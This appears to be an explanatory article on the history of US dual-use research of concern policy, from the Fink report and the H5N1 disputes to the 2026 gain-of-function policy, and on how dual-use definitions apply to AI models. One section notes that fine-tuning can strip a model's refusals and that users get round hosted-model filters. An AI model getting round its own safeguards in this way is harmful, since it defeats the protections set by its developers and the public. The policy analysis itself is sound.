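# Dual-use classification of AI models and the transfer of frameworks for dual-use research of concern

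## Background: how research came to be classified by its possible misuse

Dual-use research is scientific work that has beneficial uses but can also be used to cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads helps health agencies watch for outbreaks but may also help someone start one. Since 2004, US officials and their scientific advisers have developed rules for identifying the small part of biology that needs special review because of its potential for misuse. This part is usually called dual-use research of concern, or DURC. The rules were developed around laboratory experiments on dangerous microbes, but people have recently begun to apply the ideas behind them to artificial intelligence.

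### The anthrax letters and the Fink report

Within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it announced that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefense laboratory who had since died, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, officials had said early on that the attacker was probably a US-based microbiologist who had got the strain from a culture collection. Their statements raised doubts about how laboratories guarded their stocks and whether the public could trust the people working there.

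In 2001 and 2002, Congress passed two laws to control stocks of certain pathogens and toxins (the "select agents"). The laws made laboratories register their holdings, barred some people from possessing these agents and provided for physical security. They did not cover published knowledge, which physical security cannot protect.

A committee led by the MIT biologist Gerald Fink took up that problem for the National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government on science. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) credits the report with introducing the use of "dual use" for research that could bring both benefit and harm. In arms control, the phrase had meant goods with both civilian and military applications.

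Fink's committee distinguished between the theft of dangerous agents from laboratories and the use of legitimate research results and techniques to make new ones. The select-agent laws covered theft. The committee found almost no safeguards against the misuse of research. Biosafety guidelines protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from accidents, but no body anywhere had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began.

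The committee proposed to fill the gap with a list. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern", which informed scientists and physicians should discuss before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full. These were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
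4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. enable the weaponization of a biological agent or toxin.

Six of the seven classes turn on a change in what a microbe can do or in how well defenses work against it, and none of them depends on the scientist's motives. Nor did a place on the list amount to a ban. It meant that somebody other than the researcher had to look at the plan. The committee confined itself to microbes and their products because it thought these the most imminent threat, and it expected later reviewers to widen the list. The original classes have lasted well all the same. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, observes that most of the seven categories in the latest US policy were already there in 2004. ("GOF" is gain of function,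 meaning work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities.)

The Fink committee proposed that existing local biosafety committees carry out the reviews. Institutions doing gene-splicing work with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had run such committees since the 1970s, and about 400 were registered with the agency. Under the proposal, a researcher would mark on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would weigh the benefits against the danger, clear most projects, and send the hard cases to a national advisory committee and possibly to the director of NIH.

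The committee started there because, by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, colleagues have already heard about the work in conversation and at conferences. It also wanted a second check at publication, but left that to scientists and editors. It opposed any new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because it thought a vague label would deter people from biodefense research the country needed. It preferred the rule in a 1985 presidential directive, under which fundamental research stays as open as possible and the government formally classifies whatever it has to control. It also conceded that a purely American system would give little protection, since the relevant skills were spread across the world.

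### An advisory board

One recommendation took effect almost at once, when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2004) announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) on March 4, 2004. The board was to have up to 25 voting members, drawn from intelligence, law enforcement and scientific publishing as well as microbiology and public health. It could advise the government but had no power to stop an experiment or a paper.

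The first of the twelve duties in its charter was to develop criteria for identifying dual-use research, and people in the field did not agree on how to do that. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007) describes several rival methods. Some institutions treated work as dual-use if it involved a listed pathogen. Some security experts cared more about whether a result had immediate uses in weapons. Others wanted to compare all pathogen research on common measures such as transmissibility. The Fink classes sorted research by type of experiment. Shea noted that one could combine a list of pathogens with more general criteria, which is roughly what the government did in 2012.

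The board also popularized the phrase "of concern". The framework it proposed in 2007 defined dual-use research as any research with both benevolent and malevolent applications, which describes much of biology. It reserved "dual use research of concern" for work whose products or knowledge others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Most classification efforts since then have tried to define which dual-use research belongs in this narrower category.

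### Two disputes over influenza

The board first met in the summer of 2005 and received its first real case within months. Researchers had reconstructed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. *Science* was about to publish their account, and *Nature* was to publish the last of the virus's gene sequences at the same time. The secretary of HHS asked the board for its view. Because the virus already existed, the board was reviewing only the paper. Shea reports that the members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked only that an editorial on the security implications accompany the article. Both journals published that October, to some public alarm.

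Six years later the board split over the same question. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 percent of people with known infections, but it rarely infected people and hardly ever passed from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on laboratory-modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza research. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Health agencies learned from the finding that the threat was real, but someone might also use the details to repeat the work.

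*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reprints the official statements, so readers can follow the argument almost week by week. On December 20, 2011, NIH announced that the NSABB wanted the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the methods. The members were unanimous and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back. A month later the two teams and other influenza researchers suspended this line of work for 60 days to allow time for an international discussion.

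Twenty-two invited participants then met at the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012, read the papers in full and in redacted form, and concluded that redaction would not work. The methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could guess what the editors had cut. Laboratories tracking the virus in the countries where it circulates also had good reason to see the details, and no mechanism existed for sharing them with those laboratories alone. From a public health perspective, the group preferred full disclosure after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

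The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The twelve judged that Fouchier's revised paper did not contain enough information to enable misuse in the near term, and that the data would help surveillance. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. The six thought that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling", and that surveillance systems at the time were too weak to gain much from it soon. Both sides applied much the same test and disagreed mainly because they interpreted the technical results differently.

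NIH accepted the majority's advice in April 2012. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to keep Fouchier from submitting his revision. Kawaoka's paper appeared on May 2 and Fouchier's on June 22. The board concluded that reviewers should catch such problems early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready to print.

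### The US policies since 2012

The government issued its first formal policy, the *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*, on March 29, 2012, during the dispute. A companion *Policy for Institutional Oversight* followed in 2014, and guidance on *Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight* (P3CO) in 2017. In May 2024 the government issued a single policy on both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, which was to supersede all three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). On July 20, 2026, the White House approved the current *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

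### Models, weights and retraining

An AI model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has many billions of weights. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. No one programs the resulting abilities by hand or can reliably infer them from the weights, so people mostly have to test a model to learn what it can do.

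A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example, and they learn biology as part of their general training text. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a workshop on sharing computer-based biology, gives examples from protein design. RoseTTAFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, and RFdiffusion generates new structures. Researchers use such tools to design vaccines and antibodies.

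Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can work this figure out before training starts, which makes it attractive to lawmakers, although it measures effort and not ability.

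After a model is finished, someone can fine-tune it by training its existing weights further on a smaller set of data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can make a general model good at a specialty, and it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It also weakens the precaution of releasing a biological model but withholding certain data. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology raised this option at the National Academies workshop. She pointed out that it makes the model less useful for developing countermeasures, while a determined person could retrain the model on data from elsewhere.

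How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A developer who offers a model as a hosted service keeps the weights on its own machines. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface (API) and get back only the output. The developer can filter requests, keep logs, close an account or withdraw the model. Users sometimes find ways around the filters, though, and a thief who copied the weights would escape these controls. Once a developer releases the weights for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

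Released weights are thus much like a published paper. A hosted model comes closer to letting people benefit from dangerous knowledge without handing it over, which the 2012 Geneva meeting tried and failed to find a way to do. But computational biologists are used to sharing. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that 98 percent of published studies in computational science share their code.

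The US government has so far been cautious about extending its biological rules to AI. The 2026 policy has the White House convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). It does not cut off funding for biology that uses AI. Officials may be cautious because rules written to classify experiments might not work for models. The Fink committee had in mind a project with a particular microbe, a written plan and a result that reviewers could anticipate. A foundation model has millions of uses, its developers may discover some of its abilities only after training, and anyone with the weights can change it later.

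## Two meanings of dual use

Since the Fink report, people have used "dual use" in two senses. In export control, it describes items with both civil and military uses, while in the life sciences it describes research that could be used to benefit or harm people. Writers on AI use both senses, often without saying which they mean, although the two lead to different rules.

### The civil and military sense

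The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Section 730.3, *"Dual Use" and Other Types of Items Subject to the EAR*, describes a dual-use item as one that has civil uses and could also serve terrorists, armed forces or a program to build weapons of mass destruction.

The phrase "dual use" says very little by itself about what the regulations cover, since they also apply to purely civilian items and to some purely military ones that the stricter arms-export rules leave out. An older version of the section, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Dual Use Exports* (2010), calls dual use a "convenient term" for distinguishing items covered by these regulations from those that other agencies control. In practice, exporters check a list. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of Dual-Use Items* gives its ten categories,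 which include electronics, computers, and one that covers microorganisms and toxins.

European law has a similar structure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition also covers anything someone could use to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters need a licence for items on the regulation's list. The authorities can also require one for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be going to a weapons programme or to a military user under an arms embargo. Emailing software to people outside the EU or making it available to them online counts as export, and describing a technology to them over the telephone can count too.

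This sense of dual use does not imply that military use is wrong. An item can also move from civil to military use without being changed. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, quote the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, who described this move as people reinterpreting a technology's purpose. Licences are a way to control who gets the chance to reinterpret it.

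### The benefit and harm sense

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual-use research, without reference to military use, as legitimate research whose results "can be utilized for benevolent or harmful purposes". It also warns that its use of the term "should not be interpreted to indicate which regulations govern the export of such items". A university therefore cannot tell from its review committee's decision whether it needs a licence to send something abroad.

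Many writers count only deliberate misuse among the harms of dual-use technology, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* also includes accidents.

In *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2018) explains why the two senses are not equivalent. He imagines a vaccine supplier that releases a pathogen to increase its sales, a harmful but non-military use. By contrast, an army might study an airborne pathogen purely to protect people from an enemy's weapon, which Miller considers a military purpose and possibly a good one. He adds that some protective research would probably also help someone build a weapon.

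How much the two meanings differ depends partly on whether one considers military uses harmful. *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009) counts all weapons development as a bad use, even when friendly states do it for their own defense. On this view, military applications are harmful, so the two meanings nearly coincide. Most governments do not share this view, as their funding of weapons research shows.

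Export law has also begun to cover harms outside war. The EU regulation lets authorities require a licence for unlisted surveillance tools that may serve internal repression or serious human rights violations. The buyer could be an ordinary police force. *The Limits of Dual Use* (2018), an article about neuroscience in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes dropping the distinction between civil and military use and instead naming specific harmful political, security, intelligence and military uses. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robots in disaster relief, gives the example of a system built to map floods that may later help to watch a border, a case the older distinction handles badly.

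### The kitchen-knife objection

A well-known weakness of the benefit and harm sense is that nearly everything fits it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite the kitchen knife, an everyday necessity that is also used in at least half of knife crimes. Miller cites the machete, a farm tool that killers used in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Forge concludes that if a merely possible bad use were enough to make something dual use, the category would be "unmanageably large".

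A definition can also be too narrow. In the letter *What Is "Dual Use" Research?*, the bioethicist David Resnik (2008) argued that a wide definition would add paperwork to harmless science, while one tied to a list of microbes or chemicals would miss other kinds of dangerous work. He pointed to a 2005 paper that mathematically modeled an attack on the US milk supply. A rule based only on what researchers handle in the laboratory would have missed it. Health officials asked the journal not to publish the paper, but the editors judged that it would help public health agencies more than it would help attackers.

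One way to narrow the definition is to count only large-scale harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for such harm, through malice or negligence. Miller would accept either large-scale harm or the use of weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction. He thinks a definition limited to such weapons would leave out some gain-of-function research, which need not involve turning anything into a weapon. But these definitions don't explain scale well enough. Machetes were used to kill on an enormous scale in Rwanda, though one person can do far more harm with a pandemic virus than with a machete. Resnik also asked whether the threshold should be one death or a hundred, a million dollars of damage or a hundred million.

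Another way to narrow the definition is to test for directness, meaning how little work it would take to use something for harm. The advisory board's early definition of research of concern covered results that others could "directly" misapply. The corresponding phrase in the 2024 policy is "with no, or only minor, modification". *The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies a similar test to an AI model that monitors crops. If the model would need substantial retraining to identify military targets, it falls below the threshold, whatever its "latent dual-use potential". This test excludes most basic science, which is usually many steps from any weapon. It doesn't exclude a knife, which an attacker can use without modification, so it has to be combined with a test of scale.

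Grinbaum and Adomaitis want any definition of dual use to consider whether the outcome is attributable to the innovator. They say it would be very strange to blame a knife manufacturer for a stabbing. This criterion is hard to apply to research. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) argues against focusing on researchers' intentions, because several parties share responsibility for a risk. The good intentions of the scientists who altered H5N1 did not settle whether they should publish.

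For Forge, whether an item is dual use depends on circumstances. Under his provisional definition, an item is dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one, provided that weapons were not its main purpose. He says scissors, for example, are dual use between the airport security gate and the exit from baggage claim. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer, but Australia and Saudi Arabia restrict its supply because people have made bombs from it.

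Forge also thinks it pointless to classify things as dual use if nobody can regulate their supply. That is practical advice for nails and batteries, but it means an AI model might stop qualifying as dual use once enough people have downloaded its weights, however dangerous it is.

### Five items under both senses

The table classifies five items. The right-hand column uses the benefit and harm sense of dual use and adds the tests of scale and directness, because without them every row would read "yes".

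| Item | Civil and military sense | Benefit and harm sense, with scale and directness |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Barely: soldiers can use one, but it needs no special control | No: one knife does limited harm |
| Graphics chip | Yes, if it is powerful enough | Weak: the harm depends on what someone runs on it |
| Enhanced virus | Yes, as possible weapons material | Yes: the research behind it is the standard case |
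| Protein-design model | Yes, if it could help design a biological weapon | Uncertain: depends on what it can design and how much work remains |
| General chatbot | Yes, but so is almost any capable model | Uncertain: depends on particular abilities |

The two senses give the same result for the knife and mostly for the virus, but there is still a difference over what exactly is dual use. Guichet.lu's *Definition of Dual-Use Items*, a page from Luxembourg's government, lists a natural viral strain such as Ebola as an example, so an unaltered sample can count for export purposes. Under the 2024 US policy, possessing a listed virus was not enough, and reviewers also had to expect the experiment to produce one of certain results, such as making the virus spread more easily. Forge would exclude most pathogen samples from the category because, in his view, they have no good use of their own and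 simply need guarding. He considers the knowledge of how to process them to be dual use.

The two meanings of dual use differ most clearly for graphics chips. These chips were first made for video games and are now also used to train AI models. A hospital and a missile laboratory can use the same chip. Luxembourg's examples include a computer "of a certain capacity" that could be used to make missiles, and export controls often set performance thresholds like this. A biosecurity reviewer would have little to assess in a chip, because its owner would still have to obtain or train a dangerous model and then do something harmful with the output.

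A protein-design model is closer to the harm, since some of these models might help a person design a harmful protein as well as a vaccine. Under the EU definition, software that someone can use to design a biological weapon is a dual-use item even if no military wants it. Its developer needs an export licence only if the software is on the control list or the authorities have intervened. The benefit and harm sense is difficult to apply because the model produces only a design. Someone still has to make the protein and test whether it works, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a minor step.

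Both senses work poorly for the chatbot. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that civilian and military AI are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". That seems too strong for specialized systems like the crop monitor, which would take substantial work to convert to military use, but it is roughly right for a chatbot that can summarize either a medical file or an intelligence report. If so, the civil and military sense covers every capable chatbot and does not distinguish those that need control.

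Grinbaum and Adomaitis call language models a "generalist technology" with an ever-present potential for misuse, and conclude that research on powerful generative AI should count as research of concern. The kitchen-knife objection applies here too. A more useful classification would have to assess abilities separately, because a chatbot that can guide a beginner through building a weapon could do far more harm than one that writes convincing spam.

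### Licences and reviews

The civil and military sense of dual use leads to export licensing, in which an official considers what the item is, where it is going and who will use it there. Export rules usually do not apply to an item that stays in the country. The benefit and harm sense leads to a review of the work itself, which can begin before the first experiment and continue until publication. Reviewers consider whether the project should go ahead and with what precautions, even if nothing will leave the country.

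The two systems also treat openness differently. The EU regulation refers to exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Publishing knowledge can therefore remove it from export control, but a biosecurity reviewer may consider publication the most worrying step. In 2012, Ron Fouchier's H5N1 paper was subject to both the American advisory board's review and Dutch export-control law. A company that released the weights of a biological model could also face both systems. The two systems can lead to different decisions, and either can apply to a model without the other, as when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

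Research funders use the civil and military sense in another way. Horizon 2020, a former EU research program, required the projects it funded to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". *The Limits of Dual Use* objects that such a rule regulates intentions and can do little to stop others from later using harmless research for hostile ends. For example, a project to build a protein-design model for vaccines would easily meet the requirement, even if others could later misuse the model.

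### How AI texts mix the senses

The Observer Research Foundation (2024), an Indian think tank, wrote that export controls use "dual use" in the civil and military sense, while discussions of AI increasingly use it to mean the potential to benefit or harm humanity. It called this a "blurring of use, intent, and capability". The US government added to the confusion in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" by serious risks to security and public health. The order's 2026 successor, Executive Order 14409, uses the term "covered frontier model" instead.

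Developers' documents can use the term even more loosely. In a section on "dual use and insurgency", *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, treats dual-use knowledge, along with certain military knowledge, as "inherently harmful" in any model that the public can use. This fits neither sense of the term, since both require the knowledge to have a good or civilian use. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from language models, takes nearly the opposite position in its instructions for labeling data, which describe a dual-use concept as "not harmful or malicious by itself" and give computer networks as an example. A developer who followed the Apertus wording might try to remove all such knowledge, which for computer networks would make the model much less useful, while one who followed ConceptGuard would keep the knowledge and judge each request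 in context.

In business, "dual-use" can be a selling point. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* observes that the term has come to describe start-ups that sell to both government and commercial customers. A protein-design company could therefore truthfully tell investors that it is dual-use and tell a biosecurity committee that its work is not dual-use research of concern.

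## How the US policies decide that a project is of concern

A university committee that reviews a biology project applies tests from federal policy rather than the broad definition of dual-use research, which would cover much of what the university's biologists do. Officials have rewritten the policy several times since 2012. The government replaced the May 2024 version in July 2026, but that version has the most detailed tests and still shows the method most clearly.

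All of these policies are conditions of federal funding. An institution that receives no federal funds for life sciences doesn't have to follow them, although officials urge it to.

### Category 1: an agent, an outcome and a judgement

Under the US government's 2024 policy, a project belongs in Category 1 if it uses a listed agent, experts expect it to have one of nine outcomes, and reviewers judge that someone could misuse the results with little extra work.

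The agent list combines several existing lists. It includes the select agents and toxins, which the federal health and agriculture departments regulate. It also includes every pathogen in Risk Group 4 of the NIH guidelines, which covers agents that cause serious or lethal disease and usually have no treatment. Most of Risk Group 3 is included too, though the exceptions include HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. A human pathogen that hasn't been assigned to a risk group counts as a listed agent if it should be handled at one of the two highest containment levels. This rule can cover a newly built hybrid virus that no list names.

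The nine outcomes are:

1. making a pathogen spread more easily within or between species;
2. making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
3. making a toxin more toxic, or producing a new one;
4. making a pathogen or toxin more stable in the environment or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can affect;
6. making it harder to detect with standard methods;
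7. making it more resistant to drugs, vaccines or other interventions;
8. disrupting immunity that a population already has;
9. making a host population more susceptible.

Most of these go back to the Fink report. Items 3 and 9 are additions, and item 4 covers part of what Fink's committee called weaponization.

An outcome counts if the project produces it or if reviewers can "reasonably anticipate" it. The policy defines an outcome as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome does not count if it is highly unlikely. The policy gives no percentage, so competent committees could disagree about a one-in-a-hundred chance, though one in three would surely qualify and one in a million would not.

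Reviewers then decide whether the project meets the definition of DURC. They consider whether someone could misapply the knowledge or products "with no, or only minor, modification" and so pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment, equipment or national security. This test can exclude work that met the other two conditions. Suppose an experiment will probably make a listed animal pathogen resistant to one veterinary drug, while five other drugs still work. Both the agent and the outcome are listed, but a committee might reasonably find no significant threat.

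The three conditions require different kinds of knowledge. Anyone can look up whether an agent is covered, but predicting an experiment's outcome takes a specialist, and judging whether the results could be misused also takes some idea of what an attacker could do. The judgement depends on "current understanding", so the answer for the same experiment can change as the science changes.

### Category 2: pathogens that could cause a pandemic

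Category 2 concerns pathogens with pandemic potential, which could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease or death. Such a pathogen counts as a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) under the policy if an experiment makes it more transmissible or virulent, or better able to overcome existing immunity, and the modified pathogen may pose a significant threat.

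A project falls into Category 2 if it meets three conditions. It must involve, or be likely to create, a pathogen with pandemic potential. Reviewers must anticipate at least one of four outcomes: any of the three enhancements just described, as it affects humans, or the making, use or transfer of a previously identified PEPP or an extinct or eradicated pandemic pathogen, such as the 1918 influenza virus. Reviewers must also judge that the result may significantly threaten public health, the capacity of health systems or national security.

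This category has no fixed list of agents, so work on an obscure animal virus is covered if it will probably turn the virus into a pandemic threat. A virus as found in nature is never a PEPP, however dangerous. Reviewers don't have to consider deliberate misuse, because an accidental release would be harmful enough to justify review. Disease surveillance, vaccine production and the testing of antiviral drugs usually fall outside the category. Projects that meet both definitions go into Category 2, which has the stricter review.

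### From the investigator to the funder

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, first checks the proposal against the agents and outcomes and tells the funding agency if it may be covered. The agency reviews the proposal's scientific merit as usual. If it is considering paying for the work, it notifies the institution, which passes the proposal to its institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise in biosafety and dual-use research. An existing biosafety committee or an outside commercial one can fill this role.

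The committee confirms or corrects the investigator's assessment and makes the judgement about threat. If the project is covered, the committee weighs the risks against the benefits and works with the investigator on a risk mitigation plan, which may change the experiments, the laboratory precautions or the way the team communicates its results. The institution has 30 days after its review to report the decision to the agency, and 90 days after classifying the project to send the plan.

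For Category 1, the funding agency decides whether the potential benefits justify the risks. Category 2 proposals also go to a department-level panel, whose members must not report to the head of the office that might fund the work. Among other things, the panel must find that no safer method would answer the question equally well. A senior official then makes the final decision. If researchers discover partway through an experiment that it may be covered, they must stop work and begin the review process at that point.

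According to the policy, research in either category may still be acceptable. In most cases, a project "of concern" needed a plan and someone else's approval.

### The policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017

The 2012 policy used the same kind of three-part test with a much shorter list. It covered 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses and the plague bacterium, and seven experimental outcomes. It directed federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. The 2014 policy kept the same agents, toxins and outcomes but gave much of the oversight to research institutions, which had to set up review entities.

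The 2017 guidance dealt separately with enhanced pandemic pathogens. It covered those likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, a higher bar than the 2024 policy's "moderate to severe disease." That policy combined the two systems and widened both.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. In the New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller 2024), he called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Some of the people who had to apply the policy found it long and repetitive and complained that key terms lacked definitions.

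### Executive Order 14292 and the gap that followed

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which blames the previous administration for allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement came more than ten months after that deadline.

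The order directed officials to replace the 2024 policy but did not provide a complete replacement in the meantime. The policy never came into use at NIH. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice dated May 7, announced that the order superseded the agency's implementation of the 2024 policy. The notice also withdrew the agency's earlier instructions and called the policy "proposed." From then on, NIH applied the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which has seven outcomes and no list of agents.

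NIH also stopped accepting applications for such research. According to the University of Maine's summary of a further notice from June 2025, the agency would end support for this work by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend the rest at least until the new policy took effect. The order thus paused projects that the 2024 policy would have sent for review.

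Many of the later arguments already appeared in reactions to the order. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought its wording was vague and broad enough to curtail fairly safe studies that could have large benefits, while Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed some of the order's measures but warned that it also threatened research that pandemic preparedness depends on.

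### The policy of July 20, 2026

The new policy replaces the 2024 policy and the three before it. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, hosts the 12-page text. It defines DGOF research as research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and that could result in "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

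1. enhancing the harmful consequences of the agent;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
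7. generating or reconstituting an extinct or eradicated agent.

Officials took these outcomes from the executive order with small changes, and the order's list closely follows the one from 2012. Some summaries count eight outcomes, perhaps because item 3 combines resistance with detection. A footnote to item 1 adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, notes that such organisms could in theory threaten all life on Earth, but that some scientists think a ban would be premature.

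The larger change is that there is no longer a list of agents. "Biological agent" now covers any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage materials or natural resources. It also covers biologically derived toxins. This definition excludes very little microbiology, so whether a project is of concern has to depend mostly on its consequences.

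The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as substantially negative effects on at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An "information hazard" can also count, so the definition can cover concerns about published knowledge. The definition sets no threshold in patients or dollars, and it does not require misuse, so a laboratory accident counts as much as a deliberate attack.

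The policy distinguishes DGOF research, which the government will not fund, from potential DGOF research, which it may fund after review. Both must be capable of causing serious consequences, but they differ in how likely the listed outcome is. Research is DGOF if it aims at the outcome, achieves it or carries a "substantial risk" of it, and potential DGOF if it "could potentially" lead to it. The policy keeps the 2024 phrase about a non-trivial likelihood as its definition of having "the potential", but it doesn't define "substantial risk". A committee therefore has some guidance on when a project becomes a concern, but almost none on when the risk is high enough to rule out government funding.

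The policy is also confusing about how benefits count. Another footnote, attached to the definition of DGOF research, directs readers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible negative consequences. A large enough benefit might therefore mean that a project is not DGOF research. Elsewhere the policy treats DGOF research as something nobody should support. An investigator might well be unsure whether to defend a vaccine project by arguing that the danger is small or that the vaccine's benefits outweigh it.

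The review starts earlier than under the 2024 policy. Before they apply, investigators must attest in writing whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF research. If it may be either, they and their review entity complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before submission. If the agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which must include changes to the experiments that ensure no DGOF research takes place. The policy's definition of the plan adds that the plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Taken literally, this would rule out the research that the review is supposed to make possible, so the definition presumably means that the plan must remove the work's potential to become DGOF research.

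The agency then sends the file to a single government-wide review body, which is to make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Under the 2024 policy, the agencies and their departments did these reviews themselves. 虎嗅网 reports that the director of NIH, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the change as ending a system in which funders graded their own homework. A critic in Infection Control Today (2026) replied that officials should first explain what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up, and its members may be government officials. Members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The agencies still make the final funding decision.

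If a funded project unexpectedly turns out to be DGOF research, the investigator must stop work at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognize and report such research can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act.

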